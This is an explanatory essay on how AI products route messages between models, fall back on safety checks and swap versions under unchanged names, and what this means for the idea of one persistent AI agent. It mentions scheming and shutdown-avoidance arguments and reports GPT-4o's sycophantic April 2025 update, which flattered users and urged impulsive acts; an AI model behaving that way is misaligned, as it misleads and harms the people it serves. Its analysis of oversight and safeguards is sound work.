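# Model routing, silent version swaps and the assumption of a persistent AI agent

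## What the persistent-agent assumption is and what stands behind a product name

ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are products, and each product name can refer to one or several language models, the trained systems that produce the text. The company running the product decides which model answers, and it can change that choice overnight or between two messages in the same chat. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume a single agent that has goals, keeps them, and acts on them over a long time. How well that assumption fits these products depends on what changes and what stays the same when the model is replaced.

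In an invented example based on ChatGPT as it worked in August 2025, a potter asks GPT-5 whether to give up her rented workshop, and a fast model advises her to keep it. She pastes in two years of accounts and tells the assistant to think hard. A router (a component that chooses which model answers each message) sends this request to a slower reasoning model, which goes through the figures and also advises her to keep the workshop. By evening she has reached her usage limit, and a smaller "mini" model writes the third reply, urging her to sign the new lease. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists the fast model, the reasoning model, the router and the mini versions as parts of one system under one name.

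OpenAI has since rearranged these parts. In mid-2026, ChatGPT still switched automatically from an "Instant" to a "Thinking" setting under the name GPT-5.5. On two of the paid plans, chats dropped to a mini version after 160 messages in three hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. By late November 2026, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switched up for hard questions, though OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety. When a user runs out of Thinking messages, another model may continue the chat, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

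Suppose the potter tells a friend that the AI wants her to keep the workshop. It is unclear what "the AI" refers to here. The fast model wrote only one reply. The mini model wrote the last one, after two replies in favour of keeping the workshop, and may simply have continued in the same direction. All three models may also lean towards caution because the same company trained them in similar ways. Or the wish, if it is one, may belong to the assistant character that all three present, or to the whole system, including its router. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the leaning came from training, it would probably return in a new chat tomorrow, whereas a leaning that came from the text of the conversation would be lost.

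### One premise, three claims

The persistent-agent assumption is the premise that one AI, with one set of goals, is acting at different times. Writers seldom argue for it, because ordinary language brings it along. In *The Pando Problem*, an essay on individuality in AI systems, Jan Kulveit observes that talk of an AI scheming or preserving its goals already implies some one thing that does so. With people this costs nothing. Nobody asks whether a mountaineer's body, mind or ambition reached the summit, since all of them arrive together. In an AI product they can arrive separately, and the premise is easier to examine as three claims:

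- The same weights, meaning the learned numbers that make up a trained model, act each time.
- The goals stay the same.
- Later steps build on earlier ones.

A system can have a "goal" in the sense used here without wanting anything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, uses the example of a chess program that heads for checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Arguments about goal preservation and shutdown avoidance use the persistent-agent assumption, since they concern a system that acts now so that its present goals will still be pursued later. So do arguments about scheming, in which a system behaves well under evaluation to be able to behave differently once it is in use.

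Each claim can hold while another fails. One set of weights can act as a tax adviser's assistant in one window and a fictional villain in the next, displaying aims that have little in common. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that the philosopher David Chalmers gives this as one reason for not treating the model itself as the individual one talks to. An agent's work can also continue across a change of weights. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and kept its identity record, memory, software revision and task numbers intact. Later steps built on earlier ones, although the weights were different. This does not show that the agent's goals carried over, and Zhao and Zhao write that their results do not establish that it behaves equivalently after the move.

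The claim that later steps build on earlier ones covers several kinds of persistence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, distinguishes six. An agent may keep the state of a conversation, a task it can pause and resume, records of past encounters, or procedures it has learned. Changes in its surroundings may also last after it stops observing them, and it may keep passwords and permissions after the exchange in which someone granted them. The survey treats this last kind as a separate risk. A scheduled agent with standing permission to alter a live system can keep altering it after the policy behind the permission has changed, even with no memory of the original request. The survey also finds much stronger public evidence for agents completing bounded episodes than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months, the timescale that matters most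 to arguments about lasting goals.

### What a model keeps between requests

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in it. Training sets the weights, and using the model does not change them. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), with one pass through the same weights for each token. Two models are different if their weights differ, even if they sound alike. A model version is one fixed set of weights released under a name or a date.

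Answering a request does not change a model's weights, so the model keeps no memory of a user from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, gives an example in which the first request contains only a greeting and Claude replies with another. To continue the conversation, the programmer's software sends a second request containing the first greeting, Claude's reply and a new question, which increases the input from 12 tokens to 30. Anthropic calls this interface stateless and adds that the earlier replies in a request need not have come from Claude; the programmer can make them up.

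A model's history is the earlier messages, actions and results it reads before it answers. In a consumer app, the product resends this history out of the user's sight. Providers also offer to store the history for developers. OpenAI will keep a conversation as a long-lived object with its own identifier, and Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a thread for five minutes after the last request. This storage saves developers some work but doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI's documentation still describes each request for text as independent, and the company bills the earlier input again when a developer chains one response to the next. The developer names a model in each request, so a stored conversation isn't tied to the model that wrote its earlier replies.

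As a model reads, it computes intermediate results at each token that later tokens draw on, and these carry far more information than the words alone. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, predicts the token after the hundredth, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. A provider can save these results between requests to avoid computing them twice, but they work only with the weights that produced them. When a safety check moves a conversation from one Claude model to another, the new model can't use the saved results and has to read the text from the beginning. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic promises customers a credit for the extra cost.

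Besides the conversation history, the product loads external state into whichever model runs. External state includes the instructions, persona text, memory files and notes stored outside the weights. A remark in today's chat is history, but it becomes external state if the product saves it to a memory file and loads that file tomorrow. Much of this state doesn't appear in the chat window. Anthropic tells users that a safety check can react to words they never typed, because the model also reads memory, files, search results and material from connected services.

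Most of what people call an AI agent is built from a language model and the loop and files around it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts a stateless model, which turns a prompt into a response, with an agent, which runs such a model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) contrasts language models with older kinds of software agent, which passed from one internal state to the next as they worked. A language model by itself does not do this, so any continuity the agent shows has to come from the loop and files.

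### A notation for what changes

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, supply a compact way of keeping the pieces apart. They write an agent as a triple, which with one letter changed (their symbol for the state is Σ) reads

A = (M, S, P).

M is the model. S is the external state that the deployer controls, such as a persona description, a record of past episodes and standing rules. P is the interaction protocol, which covers the task, the layout of the prompt and the framing of the situation. The border between S and P is partly a convention. In Kang and colleagues' test, the rules of each workplace belong to P, while the agent's persona and its memories of past decisions belong to S.

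Changing the model replaces M with M′ and leaves S and P unchanged, giving A′ = (M′, S, P). Companies do this routinely, to upgrade or to save money. According to Kang and colleagues, operators usually reload the same files and assume they have the same agent. In the researchers' test of rule-following under pressure, that assumption held for one pair of models and failed for two other pairs.

Kang and colleagues also distinguish three claims an operator might make about an agent: that the model performs well, that the external state improves it, and that the agent's behaviour will survive a change of model. The third claim is about a pair of models, and it can be false even when the first two are true. Running the same triple twice will not give identical answers, because the software picks each word partly at random, so they count a difference between A and A′ as drift only if it exceeds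 the difference between two runs of A.

The history needs a symbol of its own, since it grows with every message. Write h for it, and number the messages by t. The reply at step t is then a random draw that depends on four things:

reply(t) ~ M(t), given S(t), P(t) and h(t).

In these terms, the claim that the same weights act each time means that M(t) is the same for every t. The claim that later steps build on earlier ones means that h(t) or S(t) contains something that earlier steps produced, and that the reply depends on it. The notation has no letter for goals, which one has to infer from what the whole configuration does. A change in any of the four components could alter them. The notation also does not settle whether A and A′ are one agent or two. Zhao and Zhao define the persisting agent as its identity record, memory and code, and treat the model as replaceable equipment, like the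 server.

With the letters in place, four events that users tend to run together come apart.

A router changes M from message to message, while S and P may stay the same and h grows. A fallback, which is a switch triggered by a safety check, a usage limit or an outage, has the same form and can be disclosed to the user. For example, when one of Claude Opus 5.5's checks sends a request to an older model, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the older model until the user switches back.

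In a version swap, M changes once for everyone who uses the name, although the change reaches accounts in stages. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed the "Latest" entry in ChatGPT's menu at GPT-6.2, while users who had expressly picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on that model. A model can also change under a numbered name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 10 February 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant's answers more measured in tone without changing its name.

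A memory edit changes S and leaves M alone. This happens when the user deletes a stored fact, the operator rewrites the persona, or the agent adds a note to its own file. It also happens when part of S is lost, which can be hard to spot. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents that had lost the system-level text that held their persona in place. An agent could resume the conversation in an apparently suitable way yet identify itself as "Claude, an AI assistant". A rich conversation could keep the persona going for a while after the loss, whereas a short automated exchange could let it lapse. The study covers one model family and one software set-up, and its comparison varied the content of the exchange along with its type, so it does not settle how common the effect is. It does show that a conversation can continue without a visible break when the character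 changes but the weights stay the same.

Moving a conversation to different hardware changes none of the three. In an example Beckmann and Butlin take from Chalmers, successive messages of one chat may go to servers in New York, Texas and California. A single chip may also be working on many people's conversations at once. Engineers also use "routing" for choosing a server, and for a mechanism inside some models that picks which part of one set of weights handles a token, but neither of these changes M.

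Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs the same Claude models on three makes of chip and aims for answers of equal quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, bugs made some answers worse. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. Another, on one type of chip, could insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Customers were still getting the weights they had asked for. Users noticed a problem but could not tell whether the model, its instructions or a machine was causing it, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from normal feedback.

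## How a router decides which model answers a message

A router can change M, the model, with every message, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Some rules go by how hard the message is and what an answer would cost. Others send messages on certain topics to a different model for safety reasons, and ChatGPT has used both kinds of rule.

### Routing by difficulty and cost

A router has to guess which model a message needs before any model has answered it. For example, a company might run a strong model costing 10 dollars per million tokens and a weak one costing 1 dollar. Both can move a comma, so using the strong model for that wastes money. But the weak model may make mistakes if a user asks it to check two years of accounts.

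The simplest rule uses a threshold. For a message x, the router estimates p(x), the chance that the strong model would answer better than the weak one, and compares it with a set value τ:

send x to the strong model if p(x) > τ, and otherwise to the weak model.

The company sets τ according to how much a better answer is worth to it. Suppose a message and its reply total 1,000 tokens, and the strong model costs 0.9 cents more for them. If the company values a better answer at 3 cents, using the strong model gains 3 × p(x) cents on average. That exceeds the extra cost when p(x) is above 0.3, so τ should be 0.3. A company that valued a better answer at 1 cent would set τ at 0.9 and rarely use the strong model.

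Now suppose 30% of the tokens go to the strong model. The average cost is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.70 dollars per million tokens,

which is 63% less than using the strong model for everything. The 30% has to be a share of tokens, though, and a strong model often writes more, especially if it reasons at length before answering. If it handles 30% of the messages but uses three times as many tokens on each, its share of the tokens is 56% and the average climbs to about 6.06 dollars.

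A cascade puts the decision off. The weak model answers every message, and the message goes on to the strong model only if the answer fails a check. The check might be a set of tests that a piece of code must pass, or a grade from a third model. Because the weak model always runs, escalating 30% of the work costs

1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.00 dollars per million tokens,

plus whatever the checks cost. That is 30 cents more than the threshold rule, and some users have to wait for two answers. In return, the company can judge an actual answer instead of guessing from the question. This works well for code, which a computer can test in seconds. It works less well for advice about a lease, where a bad answer can look as good as a sound one.

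A threshold rule is weakest on questions that look easier than they are. "Should I give up the workshop?" is short and plainly worded but hard to answer. Near the threshold, a small change of wording can also change which model answers. The company can also change the threshold τ, for instance when its chips are busy. A message that would have gone to the strong model yesterday then goes to the weak one today, although neither model has changed.

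Making either rule work well is hard. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose lab has studied routing's promise and inconsistency, compared perfecting a router to building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes many specialists years. He also suspected, but could not confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and joined the results, which introduced small contradictions into the answer. If he was right, M can change within a single reply, and that reply can't be attributed to one model.

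The people Goldman spoke to expected routing to last anyway, mostly for economic reasons. According to You, a company can keep using an old model for facts that don't change instead of throwing away what it spent on training. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI platform company Anyscale, said that a company with several models can upgrade one without disturbing the others. This means that a routed system may never have a clear moment when the old AI stops and a new one starts. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, doubted that the first system to come close to human-level general intelligence would be "one set of weights".

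### The GPT-5 router

Before August 2025, ChatGPT's users chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". With GPT-5, a router began choosing for them. According to OpenAI's system card, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. It sent the potter's accounts to the reasoning model because her instruction to think hard made her intent explicit.

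OpenAI trained the router continuously on usage signals, including when users switched models themselves, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. If a user gets a quick answer and then manually selects the reasoning model, that suggests the router should have chosen the reasoning model. These signals can conflict, since people may like a fast, friendly answer better than a slow, correct one. Because the training was continuous, the router could send the same message to the fast model in August and to the reasoning model in October, even if neither model had changed.

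ChatGPT used four models under the name GPT-5: the fast model gpt-5-main, the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, and a mini version of each. OpenAI presented gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. A fifth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, referred to the same reasoning model running with extra parallel computation. Developers who connected their own software to OpenAI could call the reasoning model directly, without the router. Two people could therefore both use GPT-5 without ever using the same model.

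The switch to a mini model depended on how much the user had already used the service, not on the difficulty of the question, so even a very hard question could go to a mini model after heavy use. OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and planned to combine the models' abilities in a single model "in the near future".

The launch went badly. Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was one newly trained model, Goldman reported, and they resented losing control over which model they got. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing. It also let users choose Auto, Fast or Thinking and returned GPT-4o to the model menu for all paying users, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*.

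### From automatic switching to a slider

GPT-5.1, released later in 2025, made routing harder to follow. The software developer Simon Willison had wondered whether OpenAI was abandoning the router, but found that the company was keeping it and adding something similar inside the models. GPT-5.1 Instant could now decide whether to reason before answering, and GPT-5.1 Thinking could decide how long to reason. A third option, GPT-5.1 Auto, still routed each query to one or the other. When a hard question got more thought, the user saw only a slower answer. Instant might have spent longer on it, which left M unchanged, or Auto might have passed it to Thinking, which changed M.

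On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant for every question unless they selected Thinking, so they had to judge for themselves which questions were hard enough to need it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported the change and attributed it to cost-cutting. OpenAI's own notice, in a copy at Devicebase, said the aim was to maximise choice.

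On 17 March 2026, OpenAI reduced the main model menu for paying ChatGPT users to Instant, Thinking and Pro. Automatic switching moved to "Configure" and stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The Decoder noted that users could still pick a particular version, such as 5.2 or o3, from a separate list. TechRadar's *ChatGPT n'utilise pas une seule IA* objected that two people with identical screens could be talking to different models, and that a user might never learn which one had replied. In the same month, OpenAI let companies on its Enterprise plan make the small GPT-5.4 mini the default for automatic routing.

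According to OpenAI, when Instant passed a request to Thinking in the GPT-5.5 period, ChatGPT did not always show the reasoning trace that would have revealed the switch. From 10 June 2026, Plus and Pro users could turn this switching on or off in their settings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) also record that, until 6 July, users who ran out of GPT-5.5 Instant messages moved to GPT-5.3 Instant Mini, a smaller model from an earlier generation. OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear on the menu because it was only a fallback.

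In August 2025, OpenAI gave a phrase similar to "think harder" as an example of what the GPT-5 router responded to. In October 2026, it told users that Instant no longer switched to a more capable model on the Plus and Pro plans, even if they typed "think harder".

Most users now choose for themselves. OpenAI's help page of late November 2026 describes a slider that runs from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High, depending on the plan. When a user selects GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol powers all of these levels, so moving the slider changes how much computation the model does but, as far as the names show, does not change the weights. The exception is the Pro setting, which uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna for both quick and slow answers. In this part of the product, OpenAI has more or less carried out its 2025 plan to have one model give both kinds of answer.

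Some automatic changes remain. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro drop to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium level, an older model with less time to think. In ChatGPT Business, a setting called "Higher intelligence" still lets the product add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. In voice conversations, according to OpenAI, the model that listens and speaks has been able since September to bring in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder reasoning, so the user may be hearing another model's conclusions.

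In August 2025 Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, told Goldman that developers would "spiral" between linking specialised models through a router and merging them into one. ChatGPT's changes since then fit that prediction better than a steady move towards a single model.

Automatic switching for safety appears on OpenAI's October page but not on the late-November one, so it is unclear whether the practice has ended. The switching began a year earlier, with users who had chosen GPT-4o.

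### Sensitive messages in ChatGPT

In late September 2025, some users who relied on GPT-4o as a friend, therapist or romantic partner noticed that some replies no longer sounded like it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 meant to handle them with more care. It made this choice separately for each message, and the switch was temporary.

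A user might ask GPT-4o for a soup recipe, then mention that her mother used to make the soup and that she misses her badly, and then ask how long it will keep. Under this system, GPT-4o might answer the first and third messages and GPT-5 the second, which is the most personal. The conversation would still read as an exchange with one assistant.

Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked, but The Decoder pointed out that users otherwise received no notice of a switch. A user who asked might still not learn which model wrote an earlier reply, because the question is a new message and may go to a different model.

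It is less certain which messages the router sent to another model. OpenAI had first described such switching in early September as a measure for "acute distress", but Turley's statement covered more than that. The Decoder also reported a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the model's own persona or awareness. Other users reported similar results, and some identified what seemed to be a second destination for requests that might be illegal. These findings come from outsiders testing a system that OpenAI was still adjusting, so they are weaker evidence than Turley's account of the basic mechanism. If they are right, asking GPT-4o whether it was still the same GPT-4o could have caused the router to send that message to a different model.

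On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with help from mental health experts and reported that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on messages showing distress. From then on, OpenAI sent such messages to Instant when the user had selected Auto or a model that does not reason. So within about a week of Turley's statement, the same sad message from a GPT-4o user could have gone first to a slow reasoning model and later to a fast one, with the menu showing GPT-4o both times.

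### Claude Fable 5 and its visible fallback

Anthropic built a more open version of content routing into Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model that only vetted partners could use because of its skill at hacking and biology. Anthropic judged Fable 5 fit for general release because it was surrounded by classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort requests and answers into allowed and flagged.

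These classifiers checked requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's output to train another. When one of them flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice naming the model. Developers who used Fable 5 through their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up another model to answer instead. Some other Claude interfaces switched models automatically and didn't let customers turn this off, though they recorded each switch.

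The mechanism resembles a cascade with a safety check in place of a quality check. A cascade normally escalates to a stronger model, but this one deliberately switches to a weaker one. The switch can happen partway through an answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the customer then pays for what Fable 5 had written so far and, at a different rate, for the Opus reply. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 was answering them.

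For ordinary users, the problem was false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch but went through a day later. In September, Anthropic announced changes that would cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85% and those on cybersecurity by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, founder of a company that sells routing between models, told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Developers like these can add their own router on top of Anthropic's.

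### The hidden safeguard

Another Fable 5 safeguard applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not take equivalent precautions. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic stated that this safeguard would be invisible to the user and that Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" but would give weaker help. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

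According to the original card, the hidden measure applied only to frontier AI development. Anthropic listed distillation attempts, which also involve rivals building competing models, with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry as subjects whose safeguards users would be able to see. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the hidden measure handed requests to a weaker model, but that describes the rule that replaced it.

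Anthropic gave three examples of how it might weaken an answer, each acting on a different part of the agent. The first is to modify the prompt, which changes the text the model reads. The second is to use a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's intermediate results to shift its behaviour without changing its weights. The third is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If any difference in weights makes a different model, this third method produces one, even though the reply would still be labelled Fable 5. According to a passage from the card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected little change in behaviour beyond the intended one.

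Researchers objected within hours. Many of them accepted that a company may refuse a request but were angry that it would hide the refusal. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the complaint as being about a basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or tells the user it won't. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". Another, more practical objection was that academics who measure what models can do might unknowingly measure a weakened one.

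Anthropic backed down the next day and said that, from that week, flagged requests on AI development would visibly go to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. It corrected the system card on 11 June. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. A hidden one could be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false alarms. The argument has some merit, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. But the benefit of the hidden version depended on people not knowing that it had affected them, including paying customers doing legitimate research.

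The episode lasted about two days and affected a tiny share of requests. The label on each reply shows users which model wrote it, so they can notice the visible fallback, but it did not show them that the hidden safeguard had made the help worse.

### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has since added models and changed where it sends flagged requests. Its fullest account, from October 2026, covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A separate Anthropic page covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which have their own fallbacks.

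| Model the user picked | Cybersecurity | Biology | Frontier AI development | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Request blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Request blocked |

Where a request is sent depends on what each model can do. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks, so Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes it as an acceptable substitute there. However, Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity fallback, and hacking requests to Fable go directly to the older Opus 4.8. A conversation with Fable that covers both subjects could involve all three models.

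A user who switches back from Opus to Fable may be switched again, because the classifiers can flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing that message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either rewrite the request or send it to a less capable model.

Fable 5.2, the current version, appears to work in the same way. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that Anthropic's early tests found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and that flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. False alarms still occur, since he also mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to harden an application against attack triggered the switch. He concludes that picking Fable 5.2 from the menu does not establish which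 model produced a given reply.

### Switches that follow the subject

ChatGPT's safety router switched models for single messages, so GPT-4o could return and continue from a reply that GPT-5 had written. Claude's fallback moves the rest of the conversation to Opus after one flagged request, including harmless follow-up questions, unless the user intervenes. Both systems change the model because of what a message is about, so their effect is very different from that of an occasional random switch.

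Suppose a product receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them about hacking. A classifier flags 19 of those 20 along with 10 harmless messages, and an older model answers all 29. Someone who reads 100 of the 1,000 exchanges at random will find about three replies from the older model and may conclude that the newer one answers nearly everything. But the older model answered 95% of the messages about hacking. If the product had instead sent 29 randomly chosen messages to the older model, it would on average have answered fewer than one of the 20 about hacking.

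Routing by difficulty sends hard questions to the stronger model, so it isn't random either. Routing by content also depends on who is asking. Anthropic considers what it calls account trust signals and runs programmes that give verified security and biology organisations fewer restrictions or access to more capable models. A security company in such a programme and a hobbyist could send the same message on the same day and reach different models.

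The subjects that trigger a switch are among those that matter most in arguments about dangerous AI: breaking into computers, making biological weapons, building more powerful AI and, if the users' tests of ChatGPT were right, questions about the AI itself. A person who has used Fable for months to write reports and fix code knows a good deal about how Fable's weights behave on those tasks. But when someone asks for an exploit, the product's behaviour depends largely on Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested both models and found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour, which is reassuring about this pair. The next pair used under the name Fable may not be as similar.

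## How a new model is put behind an unchanged name

A router chooses among models that a company already runs. The company can also replace one of those models with a new one under the same name, which affects users whether or not a router handles their messages.

### Aliases and snapshots

Suppose the potter pays someone to write a program that answers her customers' emails. Each request the program sends includes a model name, such as "deepseek-chat", and the provider keeps a list that matches names to versions. *Models & Pricing*, a page for developers from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the name and the version on separate lines. A name that the provider can point at new weights is called an alias.

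To move an alias, the company first makes a new version. It may not have to train one from scratch. For its July 2026 update of V4 Flash, DeepSeek kept the model's size and layout and repeated only the later stages of training. The company then tests the new version, loads it onto servers and changes the entry in the list, sometimes for a small share of users before the rest. The potter's program still sends the same request, but different weights now process it.

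According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company pointed deepseek-chat to new weights at least ten times between May 2024 and April 2026, including twice within eight days in September 2025. Two names can also end up pointing to the same model. In January 2025, deepseek-reasoner pointed to a separate reasoning model, R1. By that September, both names pointed to one model, with thinking mode on for deepseek-reasoner and off for deepseek-chat.

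A snapshot is a name tied to one version. A name can include a version number without being a snapshot. DeepSeek used the name deepseek-v4-flash for a preview model in April 2026, a retrained model from 31 July, and V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture, from 10 September. Tencent Cloud, which also offers DeepSeek's models, gave the July version a new name ending in "0731", saying that the two versions differed considerably and that it did not want to disrupt customers' existing work.

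The CloudBase platform kept the preview under the name deepseek-v4-flash until 27 September, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model*. For more than two weeks that month, requests for that name therefore went to the preview on CloudBase and to V4.1 Flash on DeepSeek.

A snapshot gives the developer the same weights each time, though chance and server faults can still change the answers. It lasts only as long as the provider offers it. DeepSeek put the expiry date of V3.2-Speciale in the web address developers used to reach it, and the model was available for only two weeks. CloudBase told its customers to change the name in their code before the preview's end date. A developer who wants a version with no end date has to run a copy of the weights, which is possible with DeepSeek's models because the company publishes them.

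### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-4o was an alias for successive versions of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch in May 2024. Each involved new training. In the last stage, the model writes answers, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

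The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

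The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released it. Because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, it announced the update only in release notes, which by its own account contained too little information. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

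The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If M is the model and S is the external state, OpenAI replaced M, changed S, then restored the old M. Someone who used GPT-4o every day that week would have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

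OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, and to treat problems with personality as a reason to hold back a launch.

### Saved chats after a retirement

Users had more warning in early 2026. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, the date already set for retiring GPT-5 Instant and Thinking. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that figure includes people on the free plan, it understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Out of 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people.

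Retiring a model removes its name from the menu, but users' old chats remain. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations and projects move by default to an equivalent current model. The new model then continues a history that GPT-4o helped to write. In February 2026 the new model was GPT-5.2. By the middle of the year, the same page listed GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro, so an old GPT-4o chat could pass through several models without its owner choosing any of them.

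Custom GPTs, which are assistants that users set up with their own instructions and files, also moved automatically to the closest current model. A teacher might have spent weeks adjusting a marking assistant's instructions until GPT-4o graded essays the way she wanted. After the move, the same instructions would run on a different model from the one she had tested. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April. Enterprise and Edu customers can also turn on older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

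The retirement applied only to ChatGPT. Developers could still call GPT-4o from their own software, so in late February a person could still type to it through another company's app. OpenAI promised developers advance notice of any later withdrawal. ChatGPT's voice mode did not change either, because it ran on a different model built on a similar base.

### DeepSeek's cancelled redirect

On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September until a V4.1 Pro was ready, it would send every request for V4 Pro, its larger model, to the new V4.1 Flash and charge V4.1 Flash's price. TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also notified its API users (developers whose software calls its models).

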